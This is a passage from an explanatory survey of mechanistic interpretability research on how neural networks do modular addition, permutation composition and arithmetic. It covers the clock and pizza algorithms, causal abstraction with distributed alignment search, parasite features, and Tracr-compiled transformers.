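| Sum (modulus 7) | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

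The pizza algorithm is unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

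The researchers also compared how well the two formulas fit isolated circles from the pizza network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the clock. But the clock formula also helped researchers find the pizza formula. It was specific enough for them to notice two ways in which the pizza network did not fit it, and these were clues to the pizza formula.

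Which program a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks in which attention was partly constant and partly learned. As the learned share increased, the measurements switched fairly abruptly from pizza-like to clock-like, and the switch came at a larger share in wider networks. Some networks may use the clock at one frequency and the pizza at another.

Many networks didn't clearly fit either description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings that passed the researchers' strict test for circles, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that the output weights usually form a visible circle before the embeddings do, and describes circles as a robust regularity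 across studies of modular addition. That may be true of published networks, but the earlier figures suggest that circles are less universal than those examples imply.

### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

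The theorem lets someone split one calculation into several smaller ones. For example, 15 is 3 × 5, and every number from 0 to 14 has its own combination of remainders after division by 3 and by 5. To add 11 and 9 modulo 15:

| | Remainder after dividing by 3 | Remainder after dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 (since 1 + 4 = 5) |

The numbers from 0 to 14 that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. Those that leave remainder 0 when divided by 5 are 0, 5 and 10. Only 5 is in both sets, so the answer is 5, which is right because 20 is 5 more than 15. Mathematicians call sets like these cosets.

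A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so the theorem can't split the calculation. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that follow one another round the circle in steps of a fixed size. The table of scores for 3 + 5 contains three of them. At frequency 1, the scores are positive for 0, 1 and 2, which follow in steps of 1. At frequency 2, they are positive for 4, 1 and 5, which follow in steps of 4, because 4 + 4 = 8 wraps round to 1. At frequency 3, they are positive for 3, 1 and 6, which follow in steps of 5. Only 1 is in all three sets.

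Each frequency therefore narrows down the answer in a different way, much as each remainder does. The comparison is loose because a network adds up scores instead of finding a number that is in every set, and some members of an approximate coset score higher than others.

The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that for a modulus n, the right answer will probably win by a clear margin if the number of randomly chosen frequencies, m, satisfies:

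m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ρ is the required probability of success, and δ is the required margin as a share of the right answer's score. If ρ is one half and δ is one tenth, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and eight for a modulus of 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The team tested networks with one to four layers under many training conditions. In most cases, replacing the first layer's units with simple waves did not reduce accuracy.

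Their first candidate was more specific, that networks with a modulus that has factors, such as 66, would learn the ordinary theorem. These networks favoured frequencies that matched the factors, but often learned only one of them, along with others that matched no factor. The units for both kinds of frequency looked much the same, so the team loosened the theorem until it covered both. The first candidate was wrong, but the team used it to decide what to measure and got the idea for the next one from how it failed.

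### Does the later account replace the earlier ones?

McCracken and colleagues present their proposal as a template that the clock and the pizza fill in differently. They compare it to a standard method for searching a network of links, which programmers can implement using different data structures. If a program is a particular set of intermediate quantities and steps, then the approximate theorem describes what several programs have in common and isn't itself a third program.

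This general account is useful, and it may even cover some of the networks without circles, because one of the shapes Zhong and colleagues saw resembles a curve made by combining waves of different frequencies. But it predicts less about each network. The template allows 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 to get the same score at frequency 1, as they do in the clock, or different scores, as they do in the pizza. An engineer who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know which program it uses.

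In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a second paper from an overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim. They accept that the clock could work in theory but conclude that "it does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the total input to the hidden units before those units apply their threshold. The points for all pairs of numbers should form a circle if attention had already added the angles, as in the clock, or fill a disc if it had averaged the embeddings, as in the pizza. They filled a disc in both networks. The team then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that those with learned attention were very similar to those with constant attention.

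This is good evidence that the supposed clock network has more in common with the pizza than researchers had thought. But there are several reasons to doubt that the clock has gone entirely:

- Their theorem assumes that the input to each hidden unit is a wave in a plus a wave in b. This already excludes the products that the clock needs, so the conclusion depends on how well the assumption fits, and they report that some units in networks with learned attention break it.
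- On gradient symmetricity, their own statistics rate the difference between learned and constant attention as very strong. They also place both kinds of network far from one that simply adds the embeddings.
- The clock formula explained 95% of the variation in the scores of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which is much more than the 75% it explained in the pizza network. Two of that network's four attention heads also computed products approximately.

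It seems likely that networks with learned attention mostly combine the embeddings as the pizza program does, but also do some multiplication. If so, neither pure program describes them exactly. In every account, the network uses waves and gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the sum. The accounts differ only in the steps in between.

The dispute has lasted partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted most of their formulas to the hidden units after the threshold. Applying a threshold to the sum of two waves creates products of waves, so finding products at that stage doesn't show that attention computed them. Researchers had no particular reason to look before the threshold until they had a second program in mind.

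### Multiplication looks messy until the numbers are in the right order

Researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used nearly every frequency, which suggested a more complicated program than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the networks appeared to use so many frequencies because they were analyzed with a Fourier transform designed for addition.

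With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 go through every number except 0:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 (modulus 7) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 6, someone can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the number with exponent 5. That number is also 5, which is right because 12 is 5 more than 7. Multiplication becomes addition if the numbers go round the circle in the order of their exponents. When the paper's analysis used a transform that respects this order, it showed only a few frequencies in the same kind of network, and the units fell into clean groups.

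Someone with complete data and the ordinary Fourier transform could reasonably have concluded that the network had no simple program. To find one, they needed to know that multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition, which number theorists have known for centuries. It is harder to know what to do when nobody has yet invented the right transform.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

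A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of things. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Permutations and modular addition are both examples of groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone.

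Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a program based on group representations. A representation assigns a matrix, a grid of numbers, to each operation, such as a permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The program looks up the matrices for the two permutations and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, the trace, is largest for the right answer, because the matrices then cancel and leave the matrix for doing nothing. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case.

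The evidence looked strong. The traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the rest of the variation did not hurt its performance. The embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly as many as the two representations need. Chughtai and colleagues also reported that they could read the product matrix from the hidden units.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They had also noticed signs of representations. But when they plotted the input to individual hidden units before the threshold, they saw that for many units it took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset.

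In this setting, a coset might be the set of 24 permutations that move the fifth card to second place. One kind of unit checks whether the two permutations together move the fifth card to first place. It adds a number from each permutation:

| Place | Number if the first permutation moves the fifth card here | Number if the second permutation moves the card here to first place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
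| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first permutation moves the fifth card to second place, and the second moves the card in second place to first, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If the places don't match, the total isn't zero. A unit outputs zero when its total is zero or negative, so the network also has a partner unit with the signs reversed. When both output zero, the fifth card has ended up first. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a finishing place, and together they identify the permutation.

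Mathematicians had already listed all 156 subgroups of this group, which are smaller groups inside it, each with its own cosets. Stander and colleagues found the cosets by checking every unit against that list. Across 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six, over 99% of the units matched the cosets of some subgroup at least partly, and most matched almost perfectly.

The scores alone can't show which program produced them, because for permutations both programs can compute the same thing. In the simplest representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of cards it leaves in place. The trace for a possible answer therefore counts how many cards that answer puts in the same place as the right answer does. Checking cosets one at a time gives the same count without multiplying any matrices. The network used a slightly smaller representation, but its trace is always one less.

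To distinguish them, Stander and colleagues tested properties specific to the coset program. The unit in the table should work equally well if both permutations' signs are reversed, but fail if only one permutation's are. The networks' accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both and fell to zero when they reversed one. They also replaced the threshold with a rule that drops minus signs, which should make each unit a better test for zero. The networks' average error, already tiny, fell by a factor of about five million, which the matrix program gives no reason to expect. They found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden units, apart from a simple case in which each matrix is a single number.

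### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the networks had learned a small set of points that the representation's matrices move onto one another. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each permutation of the cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners.

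Both earlier accounts describe part of this structure. The rotations and reflections are the matrices of a representation, and the permutations that move one particular corner to another form a coset. In the new account, each hidden unit involves a pair of points from the set. The account also implies that an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, whichever two permutations the network receives. Neither earlier team had described this symmetry.

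Wu and colleagues then used the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their program builds an idealised version of the network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network, then the largest possible difference between the two networks' scores. For example, if the right answer leads by 4 and no score differs by more than 1.5, the right answer must still lead by at least 1 in the real network. The minimum accuracy is the proportion of inputs for which this calculation guarantees that the right answer leads.

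A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures how much the real network departs from it. That difference would usually be large, making the guarantee useless, such as "at least 0%". Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the test of an explanation is whether it gives a guarantee close to that accuracy with less computation. The symmetry reduces the computation because the right answer's lead in the idealised network is the same for every pair and needs working out only once.

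For five cards, the method ran about three times faster than trying every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The team could not get a useful guarantee using only the earlier explanations. This shows that those explanations left out something important about how the parts fit together, although the parts they described may still be right. The result also favours reconciling the explanations over the view of McCracken and colleagues, who treat the coset results as refuting the claim that the matrix program is universal.

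For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete, or the calculation may have been too cautious. Even a good guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one, since another description of the same weights might do as well, as happened with XOR. But a good guarantee is harder to get by accident than a correlation, because every part of the network that the explanation gets wrong weakens the guarantee.

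The approach also works for modular addition. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yip and colleagues, which found that the hidden units add up many small pieces to approximate the area under a curve. This let Yip and colleagues calculate limits on the network's error much faster than by trying every input. Their explanation filled in a step that the clock and pizza formulas had left vague. To find it, they had to recognise another piece of standard mathematics.

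## Addition in language models: testing a candidate program

Language models learn to add small numbers from ordinary text, and researchers have proposed at least four programs they might use. A language model has too many units to study them all by hand, so researchers search automatically for a candidate program's steps. These searches sometimes find steps that the model doesn't perform.

Most of this work uses models that read a small number as a single token. GPT-J, for example, has a token for every number up to 361, so it doesn't receive 27 as a 2 followed by a 7.

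### Four programs for one sum

The table shows how each program would add 27 and 64:

| Program | How it gets 91 |
|---|---|
| Column addition | Add 7 and 4 to get 11, write 1 and carry 1, then add 2, 6 and the carry to get 9 |
| Helix | Turn both numbers into angles on several circles, add the angles on each circle, and find the number that matches |
| Bag of heuristics | Let many units each favour some answers, such as those from 85 to 100, odd ones, and those ending in 1 or 6; only 91 fits all three |
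| Parallel paths | Estimate that the answer is between 86 and 95, separately work out that it ends in 1, and combine the two |

Column addition is the obvious candidate, because people learn it at school. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) applies it to transformers learning five-digit addition, splitting the task into steps such as making a carry and using one. During training, the model learned the last digit, which doesn't depend on a carry, much faster than the other digits. This is consistent with column addition, but also with any other program that works out the last digit separately.

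*The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks for column sums and carries in language models that add several numbers and write the answer digit by digit. The models' activity clusters by the digit they are about to write, and within each cluster it varies with the carry from the previous column. The activity therefore contains information about the carry, but this doesn't show that the models use it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the helix program in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They noticed that part of GPT-J's activity rises steadily with the size of a number, while other parts cycle regularly. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. Their version combines the line with four circles. As the number increases, its position on these circles repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100, respectively.

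The number 27 is seven tenths of the way round the circle with a period of 10, and 64 is four tenths of the way round. Together they make eleven tenths, which is one tenth past a full turn, so the answer ends in 1. On the circle with a period of 100, the total is 91 hundredths of a turn. This is the clock program from modular addition, with circles that suit decimal numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with between 6 and 8 billion weights. When both numbers were below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%. To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with the activity that the helix formula gives for a different number. GPT-J's score for the new correct answer rose by 7.21 in the best layer. It rose by 8.34 when they copied in the other number's real activity, and by 3.09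 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix formula.

They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy information about both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the units were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these units' activity with the waves the program predicts, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with their real activity.

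However, the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect the model uses the formulas for adding angles, as the clock program does. A model that used the pizza program, or any other method that ends with a helix for the sum, might have given the same results.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each apply to some problems. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units raise the scores of other sets of numbers, and the right answer, 158, ends up with the highest score.

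They compared the problems that activate each unit most with the problems to which each type of heuristic applies, and labelled the unit with that heuristic if the overlap was above 60%. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation. Silencing all the units with one label lowered accuracy on problems to which that heuristic applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The effect on other problems was generally smaller.

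The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found accounts for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic, but this figure isn't comparable to the 75% for the helix program. They measured the 96% by running the circuit with its real activity, which shows that they found the right components but doesn't test their description of what those components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity with their own formulas, which is a much harder test. Nikankin and colleagues' labels are also fairly loose, because they chose the categories after looking at the units, and a unit that overlaps a category by 60% may also be doing something else.

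Researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed the parallel paths in 2025, after studying the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity that track the ones digit and the tens digit of the answer. It also describes single units in Llama-3.1-8B that track these digits, and others that track whether the answer is odd or even.

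Anthropic also reported that when asked how it had done a sum, the model described the schoolbook method, although its internal activity showed the parallel paths. It probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way. A model's description of its own method can suggest a candidate program, but researchers have to test it like any other candidate.

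### Which of the programs conflict?

The helix, the heuristics and the parallel paths overlap a lot. A unit that responds to answers ending in 1 follows a heuristic, but its activity also repeats with a period of 10, as the helix program predicts. It could equally belong to the path that works out the last digit. A unit that responds most to answers from 150 to 180 helps estimate the answer's rough size, as do the helix's line and largest circle.

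*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Llama-3.1-8B as several parallel computations, each of which is ambiguous alone. For example, ten numbers below 100 end in 1 and ten lie from 86 to 95, but only 91 fits both descriptions. All three programs combine ambiguous results this way.

The helix program and a pure bag of heuristics do differ on whether the model represents the sum before it chooses an answer. In the helix program, the middle layers compute the sum and later layers use it. In the bag of heuristics, each unit directly raises the scores of particular answers, so the sum isn't represented until those contributions are combined. The difference is only partial, because Nikankin and colleagues found that some units pass information to later layers instead. But an experimenter can test it by changing the supposed sum and checking whether the answer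 changes to match.

Column addition conflicts more clearly with the other three because it needs a carry. For 27 + 64, the helix's largest circle gives 91 hundredths of a turn whether or not anything in the model has recorded that 7 + 4 is more than 9. If the model does use a carry, removing it should change the answer to 81.

Different models may use different programs. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit as a separate token, so it has to combine digits in some way that GPT-J doesn't. Nikankin and colleagues note that people's methods also depend on splitting numbers into digits, and that their own findings might not hold for models that split numbers this way. Column addition may therefore describe some models well even if it is wrong for GPT-J.

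### How to search a large network for a variable

The theory behind interchange interventions is called causal abstraction. In this theory, a program describes a network if changing the program's variables always has the same effect on the output as making the matching changes in the network.

A variable such as the carry is unlikely to have its own unit. One layer's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. The variable may lie along a direction that combines many of these axes. An alignment map can replace the original axes with new ones, a few of which encode the variable.

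Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues developed. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the candidate program, a layer of the network, and how many new axes the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random rotation of the axes.
3. Run the network on two inputs. On the chosen axes, replace the first input's values with the second's, then rotate back and let the network finish.
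4. Make the same swap in the program, and adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves closer to the program's. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

If h₁ and h₂ are the layer's activity on the two inputs, and the columns of the matrix R are the chosen axes, then the activity after the swap is:

h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

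Rᵀ reads the values on the chosen axes, and R converts the difference between them back into activity of the original units.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They had two candidate programs. The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it might move six steps round the circle from August, as a small network trained on modular addition would. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. The programs always give the same answer, but only the second has 14 as an intermediate value.

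Just before the main processing step in layer 18, the search found both the starting month and the number of months to add with more than 95% interchange accuracy. After that step, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points and accuracy for the answer reached 100%, so the model seems to combine the two numbers there. The same happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Feucht and colleagues then copied the supposed answer from questions about months into ordinary sums. The model usually answered 14, whereas the copied value should have stood for February if the model had moved round a circle of months. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

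The results also showed that when the model gets a question such as "twenty months after October" wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. In 63% of the swaps that copied a value from a question the model had got wrong, that value was the correct sum.

This work partly reconciles the helix and the heuristics. Only 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's units, do the addition in all the tasks. They form separate groups, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Each unit looks like a heuristic on its own, but together the units build a representation of the sum that later layers use. But when Feucht and colleagues changed the sum by altering only its waves, they had to make the new waves ten times as strong as the originals, so later layers may also rely on other information.

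### A flexible enough map fits any program

Distributed alignment search trains the map to produce a high interchange accuracy, which researchers then treat as evidence that the network runs the candidate program. That is reasonable only if the map can't produce the right outputs by itself. Geiger and colleagues used rotations, which are quite limited, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require such limited maps. Some researchers want more flexible maps, because networks may store some variables in ways that a rotation can't isolate.

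Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test is worthless. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of pieces of text.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
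- The network has enough layers and units to hold the program's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

If these conditions hold, every program that computes the same function as the network has an alignment map with 100% interchange accuracy. For a model that always adds correctly, one map would show that it carries digits and another that it adds angles on a helix.

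The proof works because every input produces a distinct pattern of activity. A flexible enough map can identify the input from that pattern, and so work out the value of every variable in the program. After a swap, it can choose whichever pattern makes the network give the output the program predicts. The map has to be reversible, so it can't discard information, but it can still carry out the program's entire computation itself.

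The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third could fail in principle, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output. A more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

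Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find such maps in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models' task was to name the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The candidate program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. The researchers used a non-linear map, which can bend and fold the space of activity as well as rotate it.

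Untrained models with random weights had 100% interchange accuracy at every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't run the program. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so it doesn't cover these models, and the problem is wider than the theorem shows. The map also gave high scores for the two smallest models after training, though they never learned the task.

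The choice of map also changed the conclusions about a small network that had learned its task. The task was to determine whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, interchange accuracy for the program's intermediate values was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested where the network used those values. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where they were used.

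### How a map can invent a carry

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that it isn't enough to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and tilt the axes but can't bend them. A linear map can still connect a direction that only distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

Their simplest example is a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. A linear map can still make it look as if the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are".

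Suppose the new unit is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another quantity in the same layer, n, makes the model write "is" when n is below 0 and "are" when n is above 0. Every sentence has a singular subject, so n is always −1. Under the false program, a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are".

The experimenter runs the model on "The man next to the counter" and swaps in the supposed variable from "The woman next to the counter". The map reads the variable from the gender unit, where the two sentences differ by 2. But when it writes the new value back, it also adds 2 to n. So n goes from −1 to 1, and the model outputs "are", as the false program predicts. A swap in the other direction lowers n, and the model still outputs "is", which the false program also predicts.

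A rotation can't amplify the difference in this way, because it has to read and write along the same direction. If that direction is halfway between the gender unit and n, only half of the difference reaches n. In the example, n rises from −1 to 0, which is not quite enough. But if the gender unit were −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, n would rise from −1 to 2, and the model would write "are". Rotations are therefore safer than other linear maps, but they can also mislead.

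Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for each kind of map. A linear map can create a perfect parasite feature if one direction separates the inputs into two groups, a different direction controls the output, and:

g / s > (m + θ) / 2d

Here d is the smallest distance from any input to the midpoint between the groups, and s is the largest spread within a group. Along the direction that controls the output, θ is how far the activity must be from zero to determine the output, m is the farthest it normally gets from zero, and g is the closest it normally comes to θ. The conditions require the map to amplify the difference between the groups enough to change the output, without amplifying differences within a group enough to change it too. The conditions for rotations are stricter because rotations don't amplify differences, so the groups must already be far enough apart.

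The researchers also found parasite features in real models that had no artificial unit. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a map so that a review's topic (entertainment or food) controlled whether the model called the review positive or negative. On words outside the map's training data, the swaps made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

The same thing can happen with a more plausible candidate program. Mueller and colleagues suggested in a 2025 benchmark that Llama-3.1-8B might use a carry to add two-digit numbers, but searches using rotations had not found one. Sutter and colleagues tried a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the axes and then stretches or tilts two of them. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry value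 from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should make the model answer 81 instead of 91.

The new map worked, with the best results in layer 20. Someone who looked only at its interchange accuracy would have concluded that the model uses column addition, but three further results suggest that it had found a parasite feature:

- **Removing it did almost no harm.** The model got 99.1% of sums right normally, and 98.8% after the researchers deleted both of the axes that the map had stretched. Deleting two random axes left accuracy at about 99.1%. Nearly half of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that needed the carry at that point should have made far more mistakes without it.
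- **The same map fitted absurd programs.** The researchers retrained it so that a carry would change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of by 10. Interchange accuracy was at least 96.6% for every number. No method of addition works like this, so the map would have fitted almost any effect they chose.
- **The two directions were unrelated.** The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When the researchers searched for a real variable, whether a subject is singular or plural, the two directions lined up.

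The evidence from removal is weaker than it looks, because later parts of a language model can compensate for damage. But Feucht and colleagues found that the same model combines the two numbers in layer 18, which is another reason for doubt, because a carry should have been of little use by layer 20.

In this case, a high interchange accuracy was not good evidence for column addition. Llama-3.1-8B might still compute a carry and store it in a form that these maps can't find.

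### The dispute over illusory interventions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues pointed out that a swap can change the output by activating a normally dormant part of the network. In their examples, one direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. A second direction would affect the output, but its value is the same for all ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between the two transfers the difference from the first to the second. They called this an interpretability illusion because the experimenter seems to have found the variable the network uses.

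Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a direction isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it has no effect on the output. Suppose a network stores whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural in two units, and later layers read only one of them. The direction that best captures the variable includes both units, even though one doesn't affect the output. A swap along that direction would still change the output through the unit that later layers read. According to the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that some of the illusions may result from how researchers evaluate the swaps, and that the illusions depend on what counts as a cause.

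Both sides seem to be right about their own examples. The unused part of a direction is a warning sign, but the deciding factor is whether the part that changes the output already varies with the variable when nobody intervenes. It does in Wu and colleagues' example, because the network reads a unit that stores the subject's number, but not in Makelov and colleagues' example, because the dormant direction has the same value for all ordinary inputs.

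Parasite features make this harder to check. The direction that changes the output doesn't have to be dormant, and the direction that distinguishes the inputs may be useful in another task. For instance, an ordinary plural subject would give n a positive value in the example with the extra unit. The activity after a swap may therefore look normal, even though the model would never have produced it from that sentence. Sutter and colleagues argue that a feature is misleading if it joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the model, but they admit that "unrelated" is hard to define exactly.

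### Safeguards

Comparison with random weights cast doubt on the sentiment classifiers for BERT, and it would also have revealed the problem with the non-linear maps in the name experiment. It may not reveal a parasite feature, because such a feature can depend on directions that exist only because of training, such as the direction that determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

Researchers can also test the map on inputs that differ more from its training data. The original test in the name experiment used new sentences but familiar names. When the 2025 team used entirely new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still scored 100% on the trained one. This difference is useful because a map that had memorised how to handle particular names would fail on new ones. But new inputs don't reliably expose parasite features, since the map that linked topics to opinions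 still worked on new words.

Limiting the map's complexity helps too. The 2025 team trained a small network to use one of two programs for a logic problem, then tested both programs. When the map was a rotation, interchange accuracy was almost perfect for the program the network had learned and about 75% for the other. When the map was non-linear, accuracy was almost perfect for both. This supports starting with the simplest map, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. A strict limit could also make researchers miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated way.

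It also helps to give the search candidates that are certainly false, as in the experiments where a carry changed the answer by 1 to 9. This takes little extra work, because the researchers only have to change the outputs that the map trains on. If the false candidates score about as well as the serious one, the serious one's score is not evidence for it. If they score much worse, the serious candidate still might not be the right program, but the map probably didn't create the result by itself.

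Another option is to use the map for a kind of swap it wasn't trained on. Feucht and colleagues trained separate maps for questions about months and for ordinary sums, then copied values from one task to the other. The search couldn't adjust the maps to make these swaps succeed, so the 60% success rate between tasks is probably better evidence that the model computes a sum than the 100% interchange accuracy within each task.

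## Networks with a planted program

Nobody knows in advance what program Llama-3.1-8B runs, so the evidence that it doesn't carry digits could only be indirect. Some researchers avoid this problem by building a network that runs a program they chose. They can then give the network to another researcher, or to an automatic method, and compare the resulting explanation with the planted program. The microprocessor allowed a similar test, but researchers can make as many planted networks as they like, and interpretability methods are meant for neural networks.

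The usual alternative is to test a method on circuits that people have worked out by hand. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues object in *InterpBench* (2024) that those circuits may be wrong, so a method that disagrees with one of them might be correct.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues published in 2021, whose instructions roughly match the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with a sequence of tokens and their positions, and has two kinds of instruction:

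- An elementwise operation changes each item separately, for example by replacing every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0. A layer of hidden units can do this.
- A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position should look at, then averages the values it finds there. An attention head can do this.

One of Lindner and colleagues' examples uses one instruction of each kind to work out what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

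| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Another program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats, using a method that neither Ruth nor Tom used on their cards. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than it, and this count is the number's place in the sorted list. With 30, 10 and 20, the counts are 3, 1 and 2, so the program moves 30 to third place, 10 to first and 20 to second.

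The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph that shows which quantities depend on which.
2. List the values that each quantity could take.
3. Translate each operation into hidden units or an attention head, using a library of ready-made designs.
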